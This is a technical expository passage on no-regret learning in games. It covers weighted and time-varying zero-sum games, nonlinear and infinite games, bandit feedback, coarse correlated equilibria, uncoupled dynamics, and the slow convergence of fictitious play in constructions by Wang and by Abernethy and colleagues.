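The players have to use the same weights, since otherwise the payments don't cancel. Low ordinary regret is also not enough to make the weighted averages approach equilibrium. Recall the game with rows (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), in which the row player always plays row 3 and the column player switches columns in runs of doubling length. Neither player's regret ever exceeds 1. But with weights wₜ = t, the column player's weighted average puts about 0.8 on column 1 at the end of each long run of column 1. Row 1 earns about 2.4 against that average, and the value of the game is 2, so the gap of the weighted averages keeps returning to about 0.4. The gap of the plain averages is at most 1/T.

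A player can keep the weighted regret low by multiplying each payoff by wₜ before using it in multiplicative weights. The earlier proof still holds with Σ wₜ² in place of T, so for payoffs between 0 and 1 the weighted regret is at most √(ln n · Σ wₜ² / 2) with the best step size. For wₜ = t, dividing this bound by W gives a value about 15% larger than with equal weights, but the first round's share of the average falls from 1/T to about 2/T².

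If the weights fade exponentially, the bound does not shrink to zero. When each round counts 1% less than the one after it, the average effectively covers only about the last hundred rounds, and with two actions the bound levels off at about 0.04 per player.

### When the game changes

If the payoff matrix changes between rounds, with Aₜ in round t, regret is still defined and the players' payoffs still sum to zero. But action i's total payoff, Σₜ (Aₜyᵗ)ᵢ, is no longer T times its payoff against the average strategy ȳ in any single game, and it isn't obvious what the players' average strategies should converge to.

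For games that change between rounds, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) proposed judging learners by the difference between the total payment and the value of the summed game, whose matrix is the sum of all T rounds' matrices. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this difference is large even though the players use the right equilibrium in every round. In the first half of the rounds, they play matching pennies, where the row player (here the maximiser) wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 if they differ. This game has value 0. In the second half, row 1 wins 1 and row 2 loses 1 whatever the column player does, so the value is 1. Equilibrium play in every round therefore gives an expected total payment of T/2, but the summed game has value 0, so the difference is T/2.

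Zhang and colleagues instead use three measures: each player's ordinary regret, the sum over rounds of the duality gap of the strategies in use, and the difference between the total payment and the sum of the games' values. Their algorithm keeps ordinary regret to the order of √T (up to logarithmic factors) however the matrices change. The other two measures grow more slowly than T if the total movement of the payoffs and their equilibria also grows more slowly than T. Some limit on movement is necessary because, if all the columns of every matrix are identical, the column player's choices don't affect the payoff, and the row player would have to guess the best row afresh in each round.

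Suppose the equilibrium stays fixed and only the stakes vary, so that Aₜ = αₜA with every αₜ positive. The stakes αₜ then act exactly like the weights wₜ above, so low regret makes the α-weighted averages approach equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that the plain averages do. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) prove that the plain averages can fail to approach equilibrium, using games that repeat periodically and whose stakes may also change sign.

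In Fiez and colleagues' simplest example, each player picks a real number, and the payoff is the product of the two numbers times A(t), which is always 1 or −1. Zero is always an equilibrium strategy for both players. Each player continuously adjusts their number in the direction that improves their payoff, so the pair of numbers moves around a circle centred on (0, 0), reversing direction whenever A(t) changes sign. Fiez and colleagues choose a schedule in which the pair makes half a turn, goes back a quarter and then goes forward three quarters, which returns it to its starting point. The pair crosses one quarter of the circle three times and the rest once, so one player's number averages −2/(3π) and the other's 2/(3π). Both averages are about 0.21 away from zero, and repeating the schedule forever doesn't bring them closer.

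They find a similar failure in matching pennies with varying stakes, for a family of learning rules that includes a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. The players' total regret stays bounded, so the failure comes from the changing game rather than the learners. Average payoffs still converge to the average of the game's values over one period, because regret compares each player with fixed strategies that include the equilibrium strategy, which secures the value in every round.

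The equilibrium may also move over time. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2024) studies a matching pennies game in which the equilibrium probabilities vary between 0.475 and 0.525. Players who follow the gradient of their payoffs move in circles around the equilibrium, at a speed set by the payoffs. Their average strategies converge to the equilibrium of the average game unless the game's period equals the time they take to complete one circle. If the two are equal, the changes in the game push the players further out, the radius of their path grows by about 0.11 per turn, and the averages never converge. This calculation ignores the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1, but the same thing happened in simulations that enforced it. In periodic games with two actions per player, the averages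 typically fail to converge whenever the players complete a whole number of turns per period.

In *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) score players by the gaps of the strategies they actually play, with exponentially smaller weights on older rounds, instead of averaging strategies over the whole history. They derive conditions on how the game changes under which this score tends to zero. The players then track the moving equilibrium.

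### Payoffs that are not linear

Suppose the row player picks x and the column player picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the column player pays the row player (x − y)². If the row player alternates between 0 and 1 while the column player stays at 1/2, the payment is 1/4 in every round. After any even number of rounds, both players have zero regret, because no fixed x would have earned more against 1/2 and no fixed y would have lowered the total payment against equally many 0s and 1s. Their average choices are then both 1/2. The payment at that pair is 0, but the row player could raise it to 1/4 by moving to 0 or 1, so the duality gap stays at 1/4 however long they play.

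The proof fails at the step that replaces the average payoff of x¹, …, xᵀ with the payoff of x̄. That step is valid for the maximising player when the payoff is concave in x, because averaging can then only help that player. It is valid for the minimising player when the payoff is convex in y, for the same reason. Here the payoff is convex in x, and averaging two good choices gives a bad one.

Randomising fixes the example. A row player who tosses a coin between 0 and 1 earns at least 1/4 on average against every y, because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities even when payoffs are not linear in the numbers. The average should therefore be taken over the distributions rather than the numbers. This distinction also matters for neural networks, whose payoffs are not concave in their parameters. The strategy sets must also be convex, so that the player is allowed to play the average.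 As Holzman (2023) recalls in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, von Neumann's original theorem already covered this more general case of continuous payoffs that are concave in one player's strategy and convex in the other's, on closed and bounded convex sets.

Beyond that case, the difficulty isn't specific to averaging. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis showed in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a smooth payoff function has an approximate min-max point, which is an equilibrium without randomisation. They then considered a weaker goal, a local min-max point, where neither player can improve noticeably by a small move. Such points always exist if the permitted error is large enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody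 knows a fast algorithm. Its most famous member is computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Finding an approximate local minimum of a single function is much easier, since gradient descent does it with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

That hardness proof applied only when the players' choices restrict each other, so that the permitted values of y depend on x. Under such restrictions even linearity doesn't help. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard for payoffs of the form xᵀAy if the two players face different constraints. (The regret argument doesn't apply there either, since the best action in hindsight might not have been available in every round.)

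In ordinary games each player chooses freely from their own set, and for several years nobody knew whether finding a local min-max point was hard in that case. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that it is, even when each player picks d numbers between 0 and 1. Earlier hardness proofs for general games made one player imitate the other. This can't work when the players have opposed interests, because the imitated player would move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a payoff function that encodes a logical circuit whose gates may fail. The local min-max point solves one PPAD-hard problem if every gate works and another if a gate fails.

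These results concern the worst case over all smooth functions. Bernasconi and Castiglioni note that many algorithms converge at polynomial rates when the payoff is non-convex in the minimising player's strategy but concave in the maximising player's.

### Unbounded payoffs and infinitely many actions

A finite matrix has a largest and a smallest entry, so its payoffs are bounded even if the players don't know the bounds. Most work assumes that they do, according to *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*. With infinitely many columns, payoffs may be unbounded, and low regret can then be impossible. Suppose that in each round t the opponent can choose which of two rows pays 4ᵗ, while the other pays nothing. If the opponent always chooses the row that the learner is less likely to play, the learner's expected total after T rounds is at most half of 4 + 4² + … + 4ᵀ, which is less than ⅔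 × 4ᵀ. The row that paid in round T would have earned at least 4ᵀ, so the learner's expected regret is more than ⅓ × 4ᵀ.

Bounded payoffs are not sufficient either. In the larger number game, each player names a positive whole number and the larger one wins. Whatever distribution a player uses, the opponent can name a number so large that the player almost never reaches it. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) uses this as the standard example of a game without a value, because a player who commits first wins with probability close to 0 and one who replies wins with probability close to 1. Against an opponent who names such large numbers in every round, a learner loses almost every time, although any number larger than all of the opponent's would have won every round. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the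 learner's regret after T rounds is therefore nearly 2T. With these payoffs the game has no approximate equilibrium for any error below 1, as *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (2021) points out.

The proof of the minimax theorem in the previous section showed that if one player has a no-regret algorithm, the game has a value. With bounded payoffs, the argument also works for infinitely many actions if the other player's replies are nearly optimal. So if such a game has no value, neither player can have a no-regret algorithm.

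Infinitely large numbers are not essential to the problem. Sion and Wolfe described a game in 1957 in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1, every payoff is −1, 0 or 1, and there is still no value. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) presents it as a battle. Each player divides one unit of force between two battlefields, and the larger force wins each field, but the column player already has an extra half unit on the second field. If x and y are the forces sent to the first field, the row player's payoff (after adding a constant) is

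- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
- 1 otherwise.

The row player can guarantee no more than 1/3, while the column player can't hold the row player below 3/7. The duality gap of any pair of mixed strategies is therefore at least 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, and by the identity the two regrets add up to at least 2/21 per round, however the players behave. This gap comes from the jumps in the payoff. Replacing every zero on the two lines with 1, or every zero with −1, gives the game a value.

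The theorem holds again if both players are restricted to a finite grid, because the grid game is an ordinary matrix game. But we may learn little about the original game from its solution. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* finds that as the grid gets finer, the values of the grid games can approach a limit between 1/3 and 3/7, at either endpoint, or outside that interval.

Many infinite games allow low regret. For games in which every payoff is 0 or 1, Hanneke and colleagues show that the minimax theorem holds unless the payoff matrix contains copies of the larger number game, cut off at n, for arbitrarily large n. Holzman sharpened this result by showing that such a game and all the smaller games inside it have a value exactly when none of them is the infinite larger number game.

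For learning, the relevant quantity is the Littlestone dimension L. It is the length of the longest series of opposing moves for which every possible pattern of wins and losses would have been produced by some single action of the player. Each opposing move may depend on the results so far. A player with n actions has L ≤ log₂ n, because each of the 2^L patterns requires a different action. Hanneke and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors, so L replaces the ln n in the bound for multiplicative weights. In the larger number game, L is infinite.

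Algorithms of this type tend to be impractical because they rely on computing Littlestone dimensions during play. In *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023) assume only that each player can find a best response to a given history. Their method for zero-sum games is a variant of the "double oracle" algorithm, in which the players keep finite lists of actions and take turns adding new ones. It reaches an approximate equilibrium if the game doesn't contain arbitrarily large pieces resembling the larger number game. The number of iterations can be exponential in the Littlestone dimension, and earlier lower bounds suggest that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable.

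### Chance and missing feedback

The regrets so far used expected payments, (xᵗ)ᵀAyᵗ. In play, each player draws an action and the payment is a single entry of the matrix. The identity still holds, because playing row i is the same as playing a mixed strategy with all its probability on row i. The sum of the two players' realised regrets, divided by T, equals the duality gap of the frequencies of their actions. These frequencies differ from the average mixed strategies only by chance, typically by no more than 1/(2√T) for each action, or 0.005 after 10,000 rounds.

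Expected regret is easier to bound than realised regret, but a small expected regret doesn't guarantee convergence when the opponent reacts to the player's random draws. Suppose the column player pays the row player 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. The row player tosses a fair coin in every round, and the column player observes the first toss and repeats that action forever. A row fixed before the first toss would match half of the time on average, as the coin does, so the row player's expected regret against either row is about zero. The column player also has almost no regret, since both columns cost 1/2 per round on average against a coin. But whichever way the first toss fell, one of the rows would have matched in nearly every round, so the row player's realised regret is about T/2 and the duality gap of the average strategies is about 1/2. Convergence therefore requires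 a high-probability bound on the regret against whichever action turns out best.

Such a bound is still possible, but harder to get, with bandit feedback, where players see only the payoff of the action they took. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, start from Exp3, an algorithm that runs multiplicative weights on estimated payoffs. After each round, the player estimates the payoff of the action taken by dividing the payoff received by that action's probability, and sets the estimate for every other action to 0. If an action has probability 0.2 and a payoff of 0.6, its estimate is 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. The estimates are correct on average for every action, including those the player rarely tries. To make sure each action gets some trials, the player also picks an action uniformly at random in a small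 fraction of rounds.

For n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most 2.63√(Tn ln n), compared with the full-feedback bound of √(T ln n / 2). With ten actions, a bandit learner therefore needs about 138 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret per round. Most of this increase is unavoidable, because Auer and colleagues prove that every bandit algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order √(Tn).

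Dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates volatile, so Exp3's actual regret can be well above its expected regret. Auer and colleagues modify the algorithm so that its regret is of order √(Tn ln(nT/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. They say their results extend to opponents who adapt to the player's past draws, but leave the "easy but lengthy" check to the reader. With this extension, the actual regret per round tends to zero with probability 1, even if the player doesn't know the payoff matrix and never sees the opponent's moves. If both players use the algorithm, their action frequencies approach equilibrium with probability 1.

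A lone bandit learner still earns the value, V. Auer and colleagues show that a row player who knows only the number of rows, n, and the range of the payoffs can get an expected payoff per round that falls short of V by an amount of order √(n ln n / T). This shortfall doesn't depend on how many columns the opponent has.

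## What happens with more players, or when interests are not opposed?

The regret bound for multiplicative weights holds against any opponents, regardless of their number or goals, so every player in a finite game can have low regret. But the proof that low regret leads to a Nash equilibrium relies on there being two players whose payoffs sum to zero. Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret for everyone leads only to a larger set of outcomes that satisfy a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium.

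### Low regret leads to coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose n players play T rounds, and let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff when the players' joint action is a. Write z for the record of joint play, which gives each joint action the fraction of rounds in which it occurred. (If the players use mixed strategies, z is the distribution that results from picking a past round at random and letting each player draw independently from their strategy in that round.) Player i's average payoff is then uᵢ(z). If player i had used a fixed action k throughout, while the others did what they did, the average would have been uᵢ(k, z₋ᵢ), where z₋ᵢ is the record of the others' joint play. Therefore

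Rᵢ / T = maxₖ uᵢ(k, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z).

The right-hand side is at most zero for every player exactly when z is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If every player's regret per round is at most ε, no player could gain more than ε per round by committing in advance to one action. As ε tends to zero, the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Farina states this result alongside the two-player theorem.

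Low regret doesn't rule out any coarse correlated equilibrium. No-regret players can follow a script, as in the earlier example of averages that never settle, and for any given coarse correlated equilibrium there is a script under which the frequencies of their joint actions approach it.

### From the joint record to separate strategies

Each player's average strategy is their marginal distribution in the record of joint play. In a two-player zero-sum game, these marginals form a Nash equilibrium whenever the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Let x and y be the row and column players' average strategies, and let u be the row player's average payoff. The row player has no regret, so maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ ≤ u. The column player has none either, so u ≤ minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ. The duality gap, maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ, is never negative, so all three quantities are equal. The gap is therefore zero, which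 makes (x, y) a Nash equilibrium and u the value of the game.

Suppose two players each earn 2 if both go left, 1 if both go right, and nothing if they differ. If they alternate between left and right in step, each earns 1.5 per round on average. The best fixed choice, always going left, would have earned only 1, so both have negative regret. Each player's average strategy is to go left or right with equal probability. These average strategies aren't an equilibrium, because against an opponent who plays this way, going left earns 1 on average and going right earns only 0.5.

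A version of the earlier identity shows where the difference comes from. Let S(z) be the two players' total payoff per round on the record, and S(x̄) their expected total if each draws independently from their own average strategy. In any two-player game,

total gap of the averages = (R₁ + R₂)/T + S(z) − S(x̄),

where the total gap is the sum of what each player could gain by a best response. In the example, the regrets contribute −1, S(z) is 3 and S(x̄) is 1.5, so the gap is 1/2. The players did well because they coordinated, and the averages lose that coordination. In a zero-sum game both totals are always zero, which leaves the identity from before.

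### How little a coarse correlated equilibrium rules out

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponents do. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) describes a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both players use only strictly dominated actions. The game has two good actions, A and B, and an inferior copy of each, A⁻ and B⁻. In one set of payoffs that fits this description, each player gets 1 if both choose a version of A or both choose a version of B, and 0 otherwise, and any player who uses an inferior copy loses 0.4.

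Suppose the players use (A⁻, A⁻) in half of the rounds and (B⁻, B⁻) in the other half. Each earns 0.6 per round. Always playing A or always playing B would match the opponent only half of the time and earn an average of 0.5. Neither player has regret, although each would have earned 0.4 more in every round by replacing A⁻ with A and B⁻ with B.

Regret misses this because it compares the player only with fixed actions. Internal regret, a stricter measure, also counts what the player would have gained by playing another action b every time they played a. Farina proves that if every player's internal regret per round tends to zero, the record of play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) notes that correlated equilibria exclude strictly dominated actions.

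The familiar algorithms don't make this mistake in practice. After t rounds, A would have earned 0.4t more than A⁻, so multiplicative weights with step size η plays A⁻ with exp(−0.4ηt) times the probability of A, which soon becomes negligible. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that strictly dominated actions also disappear under regret matching, which chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, and under a class of similar rules. So the example is evidence about what low regret alone implies, but it is little evidence about what a particular algorithm will do.

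### Shapley's game

The familiar algorithms can still fail to find an equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 counterexample to the convergence of fictitious play is a three-by-three game in which the winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets 0:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | tie | row wins | column wins |
| **Row plays B** | column wins | tie | row wins |
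| **Row plays C** | row wins | column wins | tie |

Shapley's game resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that a tie pays both players 0, the same as a loss, so the payoffs no longer sum to a constant. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random.

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the other's past frequencies. Suppose play starts at (A, B), where the row player wins. The column player eventually switches to C, which beats A. The row player then moves to B, the column player to A, the row player to C, the column player to B, and the row player back to A. Each phase has to outweigh a longer history than the last, so the phases get longer. In the long run they grow by a factor r ≈ 1.47, the solution of r³ = r² + 1, and a full cycle of six phases takes about 9.9 times as long as the previous cycle. The row player's average probability of A keeps swinging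 between about 0.13 and 0.59 and never settles at 1/3.

The players avoid ties, so one of them wins every round, and together they earn 1 per round instead of the 2/3 they would earn at equilibrium. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a player who follows the continuous-time version of fictitious play also has no regret in the long run, whatever the opponent does. For regret matching and similar rules, they prove that the average strategies in Shapley's game end up either at the equilibrium or on the same six-sided cycle.

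Fictitious play in separate rounds can do much worse. In another of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's examples, two players want to choose the same action. They get 1 and √2 respectively if they match on one action, and √2 and 1 if they match on the other. If they start out mismatched, they always switch at the same time, so they never match and always earn zero. Each player's regret stays above 0.58 per round. This cannot happen in zero-sum games, where Robinson's theorem implies that the players' summed regret per round goes to zero.

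### Three players whose payoffs sum to zero

The theorem does not extend in general to zero-sum games with more than two players, because any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game. The construction adds a third player who has only one action and whose payoff is −(u₁ + u₂), so the payoffs sum to zero. The first two players have the same choices, payoffs, regrets and equilibria as before, and the third player never has any regret because they have no other action to choose.

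Adding such a dummy player to Shapley's game makes it a zero-sum game in which all three players can have vanishing regret while the average strategies cycle forever. The dummy loses 1 in every round of the cycle, but would lose only 2/3 per round on average if the other two randomised independently. The two-player proof fails here because it relies on a fixed action's average payoff depending only on the opponent's average strategy. The dummy's average payoff depends on which actions the other two players chose together, which can't be worked out from their separate average strategies.

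With three or more players, the zero-sum condition doesn't restrict how two players' interests relate, because the other players' payoffs can offset the pair's combined gain or loss. The two may even want exactly the same thing.

### Where the theorem survives

The proof does work for many players if each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player contests. Such games are called polymatrix games. For example, three players might each play rock-paper-scissors against both of the others, using the same action against both. The contest with player j depends only on j's action, so what a fixed action would have earned again depends only on the others' separate averages. If the payoffs of all the players also sum to zero, the totals cancel, and

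total gap of the averages = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/T.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* proves this identity. The individual contests don't have to be zero-sum, as long as all players' payoffs sum to zero for every combination of strategies. A dummy player usually violates the polymatrix condition, because the dummy's payoff depends jointly on two other players' strategies.

Convergence also holds when the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game are rescaled. If we multiply the row player's payoffs by c₁ > 0 and the column player's by c₂ > 0, and add any constants, the payoffs may no longer sum to zero, but each player ranks their own options as before and the regrets become c₁ and c₂ times as large. If R₁ and R₂ are the regrets in the rescaled game after T rounds, the duality gap of the average strategies in the original game is (R₁/c₁ + R₂/c₂)/T, which still tends to zero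 if both players have low regret. A small sum R₁ + R₂ is no longer enough to guarantee this. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) covers such rescalings, including those of polymatrix games, and notes that they include all strictly competitive games, in which one player can gain only at the other's expense.

In some other games, the averages converge because of the particular algorithm. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note that regret matching leads to equilibria in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's incentives, and in games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions. Low regret alone would not be enough. One of their examples can be solved by such elimination and gives both players identical payoffs, but it has a coarse correlated equilibrium far from its only Nash equilibrium.

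### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no rule in a large class reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on all players' current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on other players' payoff functions. Nearly all learning rules, including multiplicative weights, are uncoupled.

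The theorem also assumes that time is continuous, that the rule is deterministic and smooth, and that changes in the players' strategies depend only on their current strategies. Each game in the family has a unique equilibrium. Convergence means that play reaches this equilibrium from every starting point and that small deviations from it shrink exponentially. The theorem doesn't require the players to be rational or to improve their payoffs.

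One of the two proofs uses a game with three players in a circle. Each player has two actions and wants to choose a different one from the next player. Player 1 earns a₁ for playing the first action while player 2 plays the second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 if they play the same action. The other players' payoffs have the same form, with parameters a₂ and a₃. At equilibrium, player 2 must make player 1 indifferent between the two actions, and so plays the first with probability a₁/(1 + a₁). Player 2's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on a₁, which appears only in player 1's payoffs.

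When all three parameters equal 1, everyone plays 1/2 at equilibrium. If a₁ rises to about 1.04, player 2's equilibrium probability becomes 0.51, and the other two stay at 1/2. Player 2 must not move at this point in the new game. Player 2's own payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule player 2 doesn't move at this point in the original game either. The same is true of every probability near 1/2, so player 2 never reacts to their own displacement from equilibrium, and neither do the other players. The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. They can't all have negative real parts, which they would need for deviations to shrink.

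Two-player zero-sum games escape because, as Hart and Mas-Colell remark, a player who knows their own payoffs there also knows the opponent's.

Relaxing the other assumptions helps to some extent. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) let the players keep extra internal variables, such as a running estimate of how payoffs are changing. They find a rule that converges from nearby to any given isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, but each rule of this type fails in some other game. Combining randomness with memory achieves more. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, with probability 1 whenever one exists. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis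 and Xiong (2026) survey these results in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* and report that, with more memory, such procedures can bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game.

These procedures essentially search until they find an equilibrium, which can take a very long time. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that for some fixed error, every uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in n to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in some games with n players and two actions each. The bound comes from how much the players have to communicate about their payoffs, so faster computers wouldn't help. Approximating a coarse correlated equilibrium takes far fewer rounds. With two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights under full feedback gets within 0.05 of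 one in 139 rounds, however many players there are.

### Dynamics that may use everything

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the requirement that learning rules be uncoupled. The way players update their strategies may depend on the whole game, and even on its equilibria. The paper assumes only that the updating is deterministic, continuous and memoryless, so that the current strategies determine the next ones. However, its definition of convergence is demanding, because the Nash equilibria must be exactly the points to which play can return when arbitrarily small nudges are allowed along the way.

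For a certain game with two players and three actions each, provably no continuous learning dynamics bring all play to equilibrium. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all strategy pairs has no holes. Roughly speaking, if all play flowed into the loop, the flow would continuously shrink a solid body onto a ring, which is topologically impossible.

Games with a whole loop of equilibria are rare, and slightly changing the payoffs of one leaves finitely many equilibria. For nondegenerate games, which exclude these cases, Milionis and colleagues themselves give dynamics that work. The dynamics move straight towards one equilibrium chosen in advance, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way. They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria and to a set of games that isn't negligible, but that result only rules out dynamics that settle on exactly the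 set of all approximate equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, add that moving straight to a chosen equilibrium converges from every starting point even in degenerate games, if convergence is the only requirement.

This would hardly count as learning, since someone has to find the equilibrium first, which is a PPAD-complete problem even for two players. As Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) recall in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, no algorithm can approximate equilibria of all two-player games in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. A learning rule whose steps are quick to compute and that always reached an approximate equilibrium in polynomially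 many rounds would be such an algorithm, because one computer could simulate all the players. By the dummy-player argument, the same obstacle applies to three-player zero-sum games.

This leaves open whether a rule whose steps are easy to compute could converge in every game if it may take exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists unless P = PPAD. They show that two specific families of convergent dynamics are hard to compute at each step, under standard complexity assumptions, but the general conjecture is unproved. They also show that black-box arguments, which use the dynamics only through queries, are unlikely to settle it.

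## How fast does average play approach equilibrium?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the duality gap of the average strategies equals the players' total regret divided by T, so the speed of convergence depends on how fast total regret grows. If it grows like √T, the gap shrinks like 1/√T, and halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. If total regret stays below a constant, halving the gap takes only twice as many rounds. Fictitious play, the oldest method, can converge far more slowly than either of these rates. A small change to multiplicative weights can keep total regret below a constant.

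### Fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors

In fictitious play, both players follow the leader. Robinson proved that their average strategies converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum game, even though this rule has high regret against an adversary.

Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, both start with rock, and both break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They always choose the same action because the game is symmetric. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the sequence. It begins as follows, where the totals are what each action would have earned so far.

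| Action | Length of run | Rounds so far | Totals for rock, paper, scissors | Gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 3 | 4 | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Scissors | 5 | 9 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| Rock | 7 | 16 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| Paper | 9 | 25 | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| Scissors | 11 | 36 | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

While both players choose rock, they tie, so rock's total stays the same. Paper's total rises by 1 per round until it overtakes rock's. Each new leader starts further behind than the last, which makes each run of the same choice two rounds longer, so r runs take r² rounds. The highest total rises by at most 1 per run. The gap is twice the highest total divided by the number of rounds, so after t rounds it is of order 1/√t. At the end of each run of scissors, it is exactly 4/(3√t).

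### Karlin's conjecture

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate, t^(−1/2), in every zero-sum game. Harold Shapiro had shown in 1958 that Robinson's argument gives a rate of t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a game with m rows and n columns. This proven bound matches Karlin's rate for a 2 by 2 game but is much weaker for large games. For a 10 by 10 game it is t^(−1/18), so halving the gap could take 2¹⁸ = 262,144 times as many rounds.

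Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found the first counterexample to Karlin's conjecture in 2014. In their game, both players have n actions, and the row player earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Several actions often tie for best response, and if an adversary breaks the ties, the gap shrinks only at a rate of t^(−1/n). But Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that the gap in the same game shrinks at Karlin's rate if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority. The conjecture might therefore still have been true for any sensible way of breaking ties.

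In Wang's 10 by 10 game, the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3) even though no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the players use the tenth only once, to set the starting totals. While they play within one copy, the totals of the next copy rise until play moves there. By the time play returns to a copy, the other two have undone most of its progress, so its runs of the same action are much shorter than in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The highest total rises by at most about 1 per run, so shorter runs let it grow faster, and a higher total means a larger gap. The k-th spell in a copy lasts about k² rounds and raises the highest total by about k. After k spells, about k³ rounds have passed and the total is about k², which gives a gap of order 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

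In Wang's simulation, the gap after t rounds is about 0.36 t^(−1/3). At that rate, the gap takes about 47 million rounds to reach 0.001, compared with about 1.8 million in rock-paper-scissors.

### Arbitrarily slow convergence

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to every whole number k ≥ 2. They constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k) and every best response after the first round is unique. Halving the gap eventually takes 16 times as many rounds for k = 4, where each player has 20 actions, and 256 times as many for k = 8, where each has 76. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof is computer-checked in Lean.

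The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly turns a game with rate t^(−1/k) into a larger game with rate t^(−1/(k+1)). Consider the step from k = 2 to k = 3. Call three successive runs of rock-paper-scissors a cycle. In the version used here, cycle q takes about 9q rounds and raises the highest total by 1, so early cycles raise it more cheaply than late ones. The larger game makes the players repeat early cycles:

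1. In stage q, the players go through cycles q, q + 1, …, 2q − 1. This takes about q² rounds (up to a constant factor) and raises the highest total by q.
2. An added "endpoint" action, whose total stayed just below the leader's during the cycles, overtakes it exactly when the last cycle ends. The players use it once.
3. Now two groups of added "reset" actions take over. Playing the early group lowers the totals of all the old actions, and playing the late group raises them again, by different amounts. At the end, the differences between the old totals are those that start cycle q + 1, not cycle 2q, but all of these totals are higher than when stage q began.
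4. Stage q + 1 begins.

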